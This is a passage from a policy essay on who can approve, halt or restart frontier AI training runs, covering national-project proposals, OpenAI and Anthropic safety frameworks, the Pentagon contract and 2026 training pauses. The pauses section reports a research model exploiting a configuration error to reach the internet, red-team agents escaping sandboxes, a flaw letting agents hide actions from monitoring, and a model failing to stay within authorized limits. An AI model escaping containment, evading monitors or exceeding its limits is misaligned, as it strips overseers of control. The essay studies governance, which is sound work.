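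Hammond does not say who could approve or stop a particular run in the top tier. "Official oversight" might mean a veto or only an observer. In practice, the officials who ran the data center would probably have the final say, because a company could not start a run until they gave it computing time. They would have more control than a defense program office has, and that control would also cover research use as long as the weights stayed in the data center. Hammond gives no rule for removing the weights.

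Someone would also have to decide which tier a run belonged in. Hammond proposes setting the boundaries through negotiation with expert input, and suggests a computing threshold that could be lowered as training methods improve. If companies applied the threshold themselves, they would have a reason to plan runs just below it.

He wants the government to pay for models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including ones that might be dangerous, so that researchers can study how they fail before companies build them. This unusual purpose complicates oversight because the officials supervising the riskiest runs would also be their sponsors. An outside reviewer seems more necessary here than in a project where the company wants the run and the government is wary of it.

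### Leicht's company with government "czars"

In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), Leicht describes a frontier project for countries that the United States could cut off from its models. The most likely first members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, most of it public money. He says readers can treat the essay as a plan or as proof that such a plan would never work.

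Leicht proposes that a founding group of perhaps seven people lead something very like a private AI company. They would be chosen for their research judgment and their ability to build large organizations and talk to governments. Each country would appoint a "project czar", a senior politician or official with a staff of policy experts. The czars would warn the company when it approached something governments could not accept, and warn governments when they were obstructing the company. Leicht wants the czars entirely separate from technical operations because he fears bureaucracy would slow the project.

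He names nobody who would approve a training run or a release. The founders would decide by default, especially since he would recruit them partly by promising them independence. He mentions voting rights for member countries but doesn't say what they would vote on.

The governments would own the company, as European states did in the early years of Airbus, so they could presumably replace its leaders. But they would have little control over its money. Leicht wants members to commit most of the funding, talent and infrastructure irrevocably in advance, so that American pressure does not persuade any of them to leave. That commitment would also prevent a worried member from withholding money for a training run it thought reckless. A country hosting one of the data centers could still cut off the power, though this would be a crude way to object and might stop only part of the work.

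### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards but has no decision rights. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's recommendations can range from deploying a model to testing it further or strengthening its protections.

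When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's power over training runs and internal use is less clear, because neither is obviously a "release".

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. If the risk is acceptable, the company may continue developing the model, use it internally and deploy it.

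The advisory group may not see every model, since OpenAI wrote in November only that the group "may" review the results of the company's safety reviews between stages.

The advisers also depend on staff whom the leadership can reorganize. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Either way, a company can change who does its safety assessments without outside approval. A law could prevent such unilateral changes to a statutory board's staff.

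Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the company's safeguards were good enough to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and with a trust that chooses some of its directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy, but not these decisions. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so parts of this procedure may have changed.

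Neither procedure gives a government official a vote. A national project could adopt either one and add a requirement for government approval. A contract could require a government control officer to agree before leadership rejected the advisory group's recommendation. The contract could also incorporate the company's framework, so that executives needed the government's consent to rewrite it.

### What the Pentagon agreement leaves with OpenAI

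OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department shows how one real contract divides these powers. The company signed it in February 2026, within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, and Altman answered questions about it on X that weekend, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

During the session, a developer asked OpenAI's head of national security partnerships whether the company's contracts would require it to give the department access to an AGI. She said no, and added, "We control which models we deploy." Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, which summarizes a March report in The New Stack, calls her Katherine Mulligan, while The Intercept (2026) calls her Katrina. The summary presents her answer as describing the current situation, so it is not a promise about a future national project.

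OpenAI also said it controlled how it trained its models and what kinds of requests they refused, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. The technical arrangements support this claim. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, does not supply versions without those safeguards, and does not put models on the military's devices. It can therefore see some of how the military uses the models and can cut off access.

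The department decides what to use the models for. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the department partly sets that limit itself.

Altman said he would turn the system off if the military broke the rules, but not because he disagreed with a lawful decision. He also pledged not to take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, on the grounds that it violates the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). These positions are consistent only if someone decides what the Constitution allows. A court might eventually do so, but until then the executive who can cut off access would decide.

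Altman said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that a close partnership between governments and companies was very important. He was defending an unpopular military contract at the time, so he had a reason to sound deferential.

### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that, for two weeks, OpenAI had stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning aimed at deployment.

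The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days.

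OpenAI's pause also covered internal use of its models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (running the models inside the company). The executive branch has little power to stop internal use, but OpenAI's leaders could stop it on their own authority.

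Company leaders could also end the pause on their own authority. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it had happened. The day before, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

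OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company withheld external deployment when it could have earned money from the model.

Anthropic made a similar decision at an earlier stage. It delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch.

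Companies have sometimes stopped, at several different stages, although no law required them to. But two of the three OpenAI cases followed incidents in which its systems had already escaped, so they are weaker evidence that executives will stop in response to a warning alone. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay are stronger evidence.

### Expertise and speed against commercial pressure

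The September pause illustrates why companies might make better decisions than officials. OpenAI's staff knew the system well enough to attack it, repair it and restart within 11 days. A government board would have needed the same people to explain what had gone wrong, and assembling a safety case and a supermajority would probably have taken longer. If officials have to rely on company engineers anyway, requiring another approval may add delay without adding much knowledge.

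This argument is strongest for halts and engineering choices. It is weaker for restarts, because the people who repaired a system are badly placed to notice what they missed, and weaker still for deciding how much risk the country should accept. OpenAI's leaders seem to agree on the last point. They wrote in December that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, but InfoCom notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce a limit or what role governments would have.

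Commercial pressure affects all of these decisions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged that the September pause had weakened the company's competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Routine precautions can delay training more than a pause does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing needs. If that increase applied evenly to a training run that would otherwise take 100 days, the run would take 120 days on the same machines. A rival that skipped the monitoring would finish each such run 20 days sooner, which is almost twice the length of the September pause.

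Customers can add to the pressure, because a buyer that can choose between suppliers can favor the one with the fewest conditions. Before the February dispute, Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI accepted the clause but supplied its ordinary ChatGPT with the usual safeguards in place.

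A government contract could reduce this pressure or make it worse. A fixed price and a delivery date would penalize a company for stopping, while a contract that reimbursed costs during a justified pause would make stopping much cheaper. The government already compensates contractors for many of the costs of a stop-work order. It could sensibly treat a company's own safety halt the same way, with an inspector to check that the company was not simply charging for idle machines.

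OpenAI's leaders instead propose common standards that would require every developer to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed level of capability. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and a regulator using this measure would have to trust figures from the companies it regulates.

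Better corporate governance might help. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting one or more corporations develop AGI within a framework set by government, with stronger internal controls and shareholders from many countries. Wide ownership would give more people a financial stake and perhaps some influence. But shareholders could not replace voters, because their votes are proportional to their investment and many would want the returns from moving quickly.

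The public has little power over these decisions, because citizens cannot dismiss a chief executive and mostly learn about decisions from the company itself. The Intercept observed that when people asked how OpenAI could accept a contract that Anthropic had refused, much of the answer came in posts on X by OpenAI's executives and researchers. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) that governments must deploy AI in ways that reinforce democratic accountability, but a company can sincerely support that principle and still make its largest decisions in private.

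A contract could let executives stop any run or deployment at once but require an outside signature to restart after a serious incident. Had this rule applied in September, an inspector would have had to confirm OpenAI's repairs before the restart on October 1. That might have extended the 11-day pause to several weeks, a significant delay in a close race, but someone other than OpenAI would have checked that the repairs worked.
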